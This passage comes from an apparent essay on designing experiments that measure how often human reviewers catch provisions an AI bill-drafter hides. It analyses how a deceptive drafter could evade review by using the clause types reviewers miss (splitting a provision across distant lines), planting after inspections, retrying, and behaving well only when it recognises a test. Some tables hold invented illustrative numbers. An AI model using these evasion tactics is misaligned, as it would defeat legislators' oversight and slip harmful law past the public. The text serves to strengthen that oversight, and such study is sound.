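| House bill, all ten hours overnight | 2.4 |
| Reading every word once | 3.3 to 5.7 |
| House bill, 72 hours' notice, eight hours a day | 5.8 |
| BMJ manuscripts, if 4,000 words long | 27 |

The scale is rough because a thousand words of definitions take longer to understand than a thousand words of preamble, but it still shows a large difference in reading time between the experiments. The terms-of-service and peer-review experiments both found that people miss most of what is planted, but the peer reviewers spent about a hundred times as long on each word.

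Experimenters can test intermediate time limits by randomly assigning reviewers to them. The assignment has to be random because people who choose their own pace tend to spend longer on drafts that confuse them, so slow reviews could have a lower hit rate even if extra time helps everyone. Invented results for three limits might look like this.

| Limit, in minutes per thousand words | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Minutes used per thousand words of unplanted drafts |
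|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 75% | 9% | 2.02 | 11.5 |

If its reviewers and drafts resemble those in the study, a legislature can find its time limit in the first column and see how often its reviewers are likely to catch a hidden provision. With 100 drafts containing a planted provision and 100 without one at each time limit, the study requires 600 reviews, and each hit rate has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points.

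Time spent on unplanted drafts should have its own column because it shows how long a reviewer is willing to search before giving up. When a draft contains a planted provision, she may stop as soon as she finds it. At the shortest limit, reviewers used every minute, so the limit cut their searches short. At the longest, they gave up after 11.5 minutes on average, so doubling that limit would probably change little.

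Drafts with nothing hidden in them also take up most of the reviewing time, because most real drafts are of this kind. An office that reviews 5,000 drafts a year, each 5,000 words long, would spend about 420 hours a year on them at the shortest limit, 1,600 at the middle one and 4,800 at the longest. It would therefore need two to three more full-time reviewers to move from the shortest limit to the longest and raise the hit rate from 20% to 75%.

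Experimenters should also record how reviewers vote when they run out of time to finish the draft. A reviewer may approve it because she has found nothing, or veto it because she won't approve what she hasn't read. If many reviewers choose the veto, a tight time limit will raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, even if no one finds a hidden provision.

### Unfair to reviewers or too kind to the institution?

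Reviewers could fairly complain about a test with realistic time limits. Someone who catches 60% of the hidden provisions in the part she reads does better than the BMJ's reviewers did, but a newspaper could report that she missed 88% of all the hidden provisions. She missed most of those because she didn't have time to read them, and she didn't set the time limit. Scores from tests with tight limits shouldn't be used to rank or discipline individuals, and they should appear next to the share of the draft that reviewers had time to read.

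Generous limits, by contrast, can overstate how many hidden provisions reviewers would catch in practice. Suppose reviewers catch 75% in a study that allows 16 minutes per thousand words, but the legislature allows only 2.4. The legislature might then rely on human approval to stop an AI drafter when the real rate is closer to a third. This seems worse than giving reviewers an unfairly low score, because a footnote can explain an unfair score, whereas false confidence could let harmful provisions into law.

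A realistic limit is less obvious than the overnight vote suggests, because a member of Congress doesn't read alone. Staff, party leaders, lobbyists and journalists also read bills, and a limit based on one member's evening would leave out their reading. But adding up everybody's hours would allow too much time, because many of them read the same pages and what they find may not reach the member before she votes.

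A study can test reviewers under two time limits, one taken from the legislature's own records and one much longer. If reviewers catch 20% of hidden provisions under the real limit and 75% under the longer one, a waiting period that the majority can't waive would probably help. If they catch 20% and 25%, another two days with the text would achieve little, and they need shorter bills, better tools or different training.

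## What can a measured detection rate show about real use?

In a ratification experiment, the experimenters choose what kind of provision to plant and assign it to drafts at random. A drafter with something to hide in a legislature can choose both the provision and the draft, and can wait for a good moment. Reviewers who catch 75% of planted provisions in a careful study might therefore catch far fewer of that drafter's provisions.

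### A drafter that knows the weak spot

Suppose a study plants equal numbers of four kinds of clause.

| Kind of clause | Caught |
|---|---|
| New spending in the main text | 95% |
| A changed date or amount | 90% |
| A narrow definition | 85% |
| Two distant lines that only work together | 30% |
| Average | 75% |

The average detection rate applies to a drafter that picks among the four kinds of clause at random. A drafter that knows reviewers rarely connect distant lines will use only the last kind, and reviewers will catch 30% of its clauses. The average also depends on how many clauses of each kind the experimenters wrote. If half the clauses had been of the last kind and the rest split evenly among the other three, the same reviewers would have caught 60%.

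A drafter could learn about the weak spot from the published study, or by trial and error if it sees the reviewers' reasons. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) deals with a similar problem. A country that expects inspectors to sample its factory output may tamper with what they sample from, which lowers their chance of finding a violation. Language models can at least follow instructions to disguise an aim. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) describes a prompt that told a model to propose changes to a bill that would raise a company's profits, and to justify those changes with broader reasons.

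A study should report the hit rate for each kind of clause, but a rate based on few clauses is imprecise. If reviewers caught 6 of 20 clauses of one kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%. The lowest of several measured rates also tends to fall below the true rate for that kind. If the true rate were 75% for each of four kinds, with 20 clauses per kind, the lowest measured rate would still average about 65%. Experimenters should test the weakest kind again with new clauses.

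Reviewers can adapt as well. If they spend less time on the easy kinds and more on comparing lines that are far apart, they might catch 80% of each of the three easy kinds and 60% of the fourth. The average is still 75%, but they now catch the drafter's best option twice as often.

### Is it worth planting anything?

The base rate also depends on the drafter, which may decide that hiding a clause isn't worth the risk. Game theorists study such decisions as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field back to arms control in the 1960s and treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the party being tested may try to avoid detection.

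Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when an inspector deters violations altogether. Suppose every draft gets reviewed and there are no false alarms. Planting a provision is then a bad bet for the drafter if:

hit rate > gain from success / (gain from success + loss if caught)

A hit rate above 50% is enough to deter the drafter if it would gain as much from a success as it would lose from being caught. If it would gain four times as much as it would lose, the hit rate must be above 80%. With a hit rate of 30%, as for the clauses split between distant lines, reviewers deter the drafter only if its gain is less than about 43% of its loss.

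False alarms complicate this. If the drafter never plants anything, review produces nothing but false alarms, and the legislature has a reason to stop reviewing. Once it stops, the drafter has a reason to start planting. Avenhaus shows that neither side can then settle on always doing the same thing. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the drafter plants provisions just often enough that the legislature is indifferent between reviewing a draft and letting it through. With M as the harm from a missed provision and V as the harm from a wrong veto, the odds that a draft contains a planted provision are:

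odds = (V / M) × (false-alarm rate / hit rate)

This is the earlier break-even ratio solved for the base rate. If M is 50 times V, and reviewers have the 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate of the first example, the odds are 1 to 400 and the base rate is about 0.25%. For the reviewers who vetoed 70% of drafts with the line about fees and 55% without it, the base rate is about 1.5%. Reviewers who are better at distinguishing drafts with planted provisions from those without therefore face fewer planted provisions, so a comparison of two legislatures shouldn't assume the same base rate for both.

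The formula leaves out the penalty for being caught. A heavier penalty makes each review more of a deterrent, so the legislature can review fewer drafts. The table continues the example with the 80% hit rate and assumes that false alarms have no consequences for the drafter.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain from success | Drafts reviewed | Drafts with a planted provision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63% | 0.25% |
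| Twice as large | 42% | 0.25% |
| Four times as large | 25% | 0.25% |

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, divided 196 participants into inspectees, who could steal money from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. The theory correctly predicted that heavier punishment would reduce inspection, but not that it would also reduce theft. Participants learned slowly, so they may not have reached the equilibrium.

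It is also unclear what would deter an AI drafter from hiding a provision. A developer could retrain or withdraw the model, but this deters the model only if the prospect affects what it writes. Penalties might do more to deter the people who deploy it.

The legislature could instead announce a review policy and stick to it. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector publicly commits to raising alarms just readily enough that the other side obeys the rules. If the drafter would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from being caught, reviewers need a hit rate of 90% to deter it. With a d′ of 2.12, they can reach that rate by accepting a false-alarm rate of about 20%. If the policy works, the drafter plants nothing, so every alarm is false. A legislature that judged the reviewers by this record would probably dismiss them, which would give the drafter a reason to start planting.

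### Waiting for the inspectors to finish

A drafter can also choose when to plant a provision. Suppose an office has enough lawyers to read one of the next three drafts closely, and a close reading always finds a planted provision. The drafter wants to get one provision through and can see which drafts the lawyers have read closely. It would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding.

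The lawyers could choose one of the three drafts at random to read. The drafter would then do best to wait until they had read one and plant its provision in the next. If they hadn't read either of the first two, it would plant nothing in the third. It would succeed two-thirds of the time and never get caught.

This is a small case of a game that Dresher analysed, and a formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the lawyers' best schedule. They should read the first draft with probability 1/4. If they skip it, they should read the second with probability 1/3, and if they skip that too, they should read the third. They therefore read the last draft half the time. A drafter that waits until then now succeeds only half the time, and it does no better on average by planting earlier.

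Von Stengel extends the game to drafters that want to plant several provisions of different value. The lawyers' best schedule doesn't depend on how many provisions the drafter has already got through, so they can follow it even though they usually won't know what was in the drafts they skipped. If they also commit to the schedule publicly, the drafter in the model plants nothing while the lawyers have readings left.

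Reviewers in a ratification experiment see every draft, but their attention varies. They may read less closely late in a session, before a recess or after twenty clean drafts. If experimenters plant hidden provisions at random moments, they measure the average detection rate across these conditions. To test whether reviewers catch fewer provisions when the drafter picks the moment, experimenters could let the drafter choose it in half of the trials and compare the two detection rates.

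### Ten attempts

Reviewers who catch 80% of planted provisions will probably miss at least one if the drafter keeps trying. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If reviewers catch 95%, the chance is still 40%, and they would need to catch about 99% to bring it down to 10%.

These figures assume that nothing happens to a drafter when reviewers catch it. In the games of Dresher and von Stengel, a caught violation ends the game. A legislature could similarly stop using an AI drafter after one or several catches.

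| Response to a catch, at an 80% hit rate | Chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Withdraw the drafter after the third catch | 49% |
| Withdraw the drafter after the first catch | 20% |

The last figure is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. How a legislature responds to a catch can therefore matter as much as the hit rate, and an experiment that treats each draft separately doesn't measure that response.

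Withdrawing a drafting system after a single flag also removes honest systems. If reviewers mistakenly flag one in ten clean drafts, an honest system has about a 35% chance of surviving ten drafts. Someone has to decide whether a clause was planted or was a mistake, and AI drafters make many ordinary mistakes. Experimenters can check the planter's brief, but in real use there may be no such record.

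Attempts aren't fully independent either. A drafter that gets one split clause past a group of reviewers will probably get the next one past them too. Experimenters can measure this by giving the same reviewers several clauses of one kind.

### Five reviewers instead of one

A legislature has many members, so it may catch more hidden provisions than a single reviewer's hit rate suggests. Suppose five reviewers each catch 40% of planted provisions and wrongly object to 10% of unplanted drafts, all independently. If any one of them can veto a draft, they stop 92% of the planted provisions, but also 41% of the unplanted drafts. The legislature can instead require more than one objection for a veto. The last column assumes that 1% of drafts contain a hidden provision. For each rule, it shows how many times as harmful a missed provision must be as a wrong veto for that rule to have the lowest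 expected harm.

| Objections needed, out of 5 | Planted provisions stopped | Unplanted drafts stopped | Best if M / V is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 41% | 125 to 750 |
| 2 | 66% | 8% | 21 to 125 |
| 3 | 32% | 1% | 3.5 to 21 |

*Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* reports an experiment on such rules in which each group member saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven performed best under a simple majority and got worse when the rule required a larger one. A single-objection veto requires fewer votes than a simple majority, so this evidence bears on it only indirectly. A legislature that fears misses much more than wrong vetoes may still prefer the single-objection rule.

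The 92% figure depends heavily on the reviewers missing different things. If they all catch 80% of the same half of the planted provisions and none of the other half, perhaps because nobody on the panel compares distant definitions, each reviewer still catches 40% overall. But the five together catch only 50%, and adding more reviewers like them would not raise this. A drafter that knew which kinds of provision the panel misses could use only those, and all of them would get through.

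Less extreme blind spots also reduce the gain. If each reviewer catches 70% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other half, five reviewers together stop 70% of all cases, compared with 92% if each had an independent 40% chance of catching any case. Shared habits can also reduce false alarms, since five people who object to the same odd but harmless clause stop only one draft.

A study can check for this by having several people review the same draft separately. If two reviewers each catch 40% of the provisions and their misses are independent, both will miss 36%. In the example where every reviewer misses the same half of the provisions, both miss 52%. When a study finds more shared misses than independence would predict, adding a reviewer with different training will probably help more than adding another with the same training.

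Reviewers who talk to each other or read the same summary are also not independent. In a legislature, many members follow the advice of a few colleagues who have read the bill. Multiplying the members' miss rates as if each had read it alone would greatly understate the chance that they all miss a hidden provision.

### No misses in thirty

If reviewers catch all 30 planted provisions in a study, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. Reviewers who miss one provision in ten have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score isn't enough to show that human approval works.

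The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on a rate at 3/n when no events occur in n trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They give the rule for more than 30 cases. At 30 it is approximate, giving 10% where an exact calculation gives 9.5%.

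| Planted reviews, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Ten attempts would then succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

The miss rate is less certain for any one kind of provision. If the 30 provisions were spread over four kinds, reviewers saw only seven or eight of each, and the miss rate for one kind could still be about a third. To put an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate for each kind, the study would need 300 reviews per kind, or 1,200 in all, with no misses.

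The rule also applies when reviewers have found nothing in real use. If a legislature has reviewed 1,000 AI drafts and found no hidden provision, then at most about 0.3% of drafts contain one that its reviewers would catch. With a hit rate of 80%, the limit for all hidden provisions is roughly 0.4% of drafts, and with a hit rate of 30% it is 1%, or ten in those 1,000 drafts. Both limits assume that the drafter behaves the same way throughout, so they don't apply if it is waiting for an important bill before hiding a provision.

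### Polished drafts, loyal readers

Even if the experimenters allow for all of this, their reviewers and drafts will differ from real ones. One difference is how finished a draft looks. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, had 903 office workers evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal contained two deliberate flaws. It would build a self-help site with no plan for getting employees to use it, and it would judge success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

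Each worker read a rough version, an AI-polished version, or the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback. Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag the other than readers of the rough version. They also took 62% longer, so haste doesn't explain the misses. The label removed most of the effect.

This result calls for caution because Atlassian ran the study itself and gives relative changes without the underlying rates, so a 22% fall could be from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 8%. A language model also coded the written answers. The flaws were weaknesses in a plan that people could comment on, which is quite different from a hidden clause in a bill they can only approve or veto.

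If the result does carry over to real use, reviewers may be less likely to catch hidden provisions at ratification, because a bill that is ready for a vote looks finished and nobody can truthfully label it an early draft. Experimenters should give their drafts the same polish as real bills, because rough drafts could make reviewers look more alert than they would be in real use.

In Atlassian's study, polish made little difference to managers and to people over 45. Expertise may protect reviewers from being swayed by polish, and a study that recruits students could understate how well legislators would do. But the evidence on expertise is mixed. Trained reviewers for the BMJ still missed about two-thirds of the planted errors, and experienced police supervisors approved reports they rated as less complete. Atlassian's study may also have included too few managers to reveal a moderate effect.

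Reviewers in an experiment usually have no party stake in the draft, whereas members of Congress often vote on drafts their own leaders wrote. Most House Republicans voted for the bill that let senators sue the government, although many of them disliked that section. Loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because the shutdown also put pressure on them. To isolate the effect of loyalty, experimenters could tell half of the reviewers that the draft comes from their own party and the other half that it comes from the opposing party. Loyalty affects reading if the first half finds fewer hidden clauses, but affects only the vote if that half finds as many and vetoes the draft less often.

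Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. A legislator whose seat depends on a bill may read it more carefully than a paid volunteer would, or give it to better readers. But she may also be more reluctant to veto it, because a veto has consequences for her that it doesn't have for the volunteer.

People who know they are in a test of hidden clauses will look for them. The students who joined NameDrop were not warned. Experimenters could tell some reviewers that the study is about housing policy and others that a draft may contain a hidden clause. The difference between the two groups' hit rates would show how much of the hit rate comes from the warning.

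The drafter may also recognise a test. Avenhaus compared his theory with ticket inspections in Munich, where the actual fares, fines and frequency of checks roughly matched the model. Under the model, fines should have covered the cost of inspection, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. An AI drafter that can tell an experiment from ordinary work could similarly behave well only during the experiment. Its ability to recognise the test doesn't affect the hit rate if the experimenters write the planted provisions themselves, but a study that lets the drafter choose what to plant could badly underestimate that rate.

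### Clauses from a real drafter

Planted provisions may also differ from the ones a real drafter would hide. In software, as described earlier, artificial bugs have mostly been easier to find than natural ones, so we shouldn't assume that planted clauses are representative. But the software results can't tell us how large the difference is for policy drafts, because natural bugs are accidents, while drafters hide provisions deliberately.

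Experimenters could check whether their invented clauses are too easy to catch by including some clauses that real legislators overlooked. For example, they could apply the AI moratorium's structure to a different subject, so that nobody recognises it, and compare how often reviewers catch it with how often they catch the invented clauses. The borrowed clauses would be harder than average, because somebody has already missed them. But if reviewers catch 90% of the invented clauses and 30% of the borrowed ones, the invented ones are probably too easy.

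The detection rate also depends on the drafter's skill. If reviewers catch 75% of the clauses from one model and 45% of those from its successor, the older figure is of little use to a legislature that adopts the newer model. An experiment therefore needs repeating when the model changes, or when the same model gets better instructions or access to reviewers' past objections. Keeping a set of human-written clauses in every round would help show whether the drafter or the reviewers had changed.

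### What to report

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what somebody claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The paper applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those subjects, but not the claim that it reasons like a scientist. Similarly, a hit rate of 75% supports a claim about the reviewers, clauses and time limits tested, but not the claim that human approval stops three-quarters of whatever an AI system might hide.

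Readers can only match a claim to the test if the study reports enough of its details.

| Choice | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| Reference standard | Results under the planter's brief, the mandate, materiality and informed objection, plus a panel's votes on harm |
| Catch | Results for any veto, locating the clause, describing its effect, and a veto that cites it |
| Base rate | The rate in the study, and predictive values for several others |
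| Time | Hit and false-alarm rates at two or more limits |
| Clauses | The hit rate for each kind, including the lowest |
| Reviewers | Who they were, what they knew, and how often they missed the same clauses |
| Drafter | The model and version, its instructions, and whether it could adapt |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for every rate |

Publishing the hit rate for each kind of clause could help a dishonest drafter learn which kinds reviewers often miss. The experimenters can keep the clauses private, which also lets them use the clauses again. Hiding the rates seems worse than publishing them, because a legislature can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about.

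A more practical objection is that people can quote selectively from so many numbers. Four reference standards, four definitions of a catch, three base rates and three time limits already give 144 possible hit rates, though some combinations make little sense. In the bus example, a company selling an AI drafter could quote the 60% who vetoed the bill, and its critics could quote the 15% who vetoed it because of the planted clause.

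Experimenters can reduce this problem by registering one primary measure before they collect data. A reasonable choice would be the share of reviewers who correctly describe the effect of a planted provision within the legislature's real time limit, since this doesn't require anyone to decide whether the provision is harmful. A pilot study could identify the kind of provision reviewers do worst on, and the main study could then apply the measure to new provisions of that kind. Everything else would be a secondary result. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly want developers to state, before they deploy a system in fields such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations are meant to support.

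Registration doesn't stop anyone from quoting the 60%, but it lets readers see that the experimenters had promised to report a different number. Experimenters could also register a flattering measure. To guard against this in the case of the deposit bill, the tenants' union and the landlords' association could choose the measure together, before either knows which result it would prefer.
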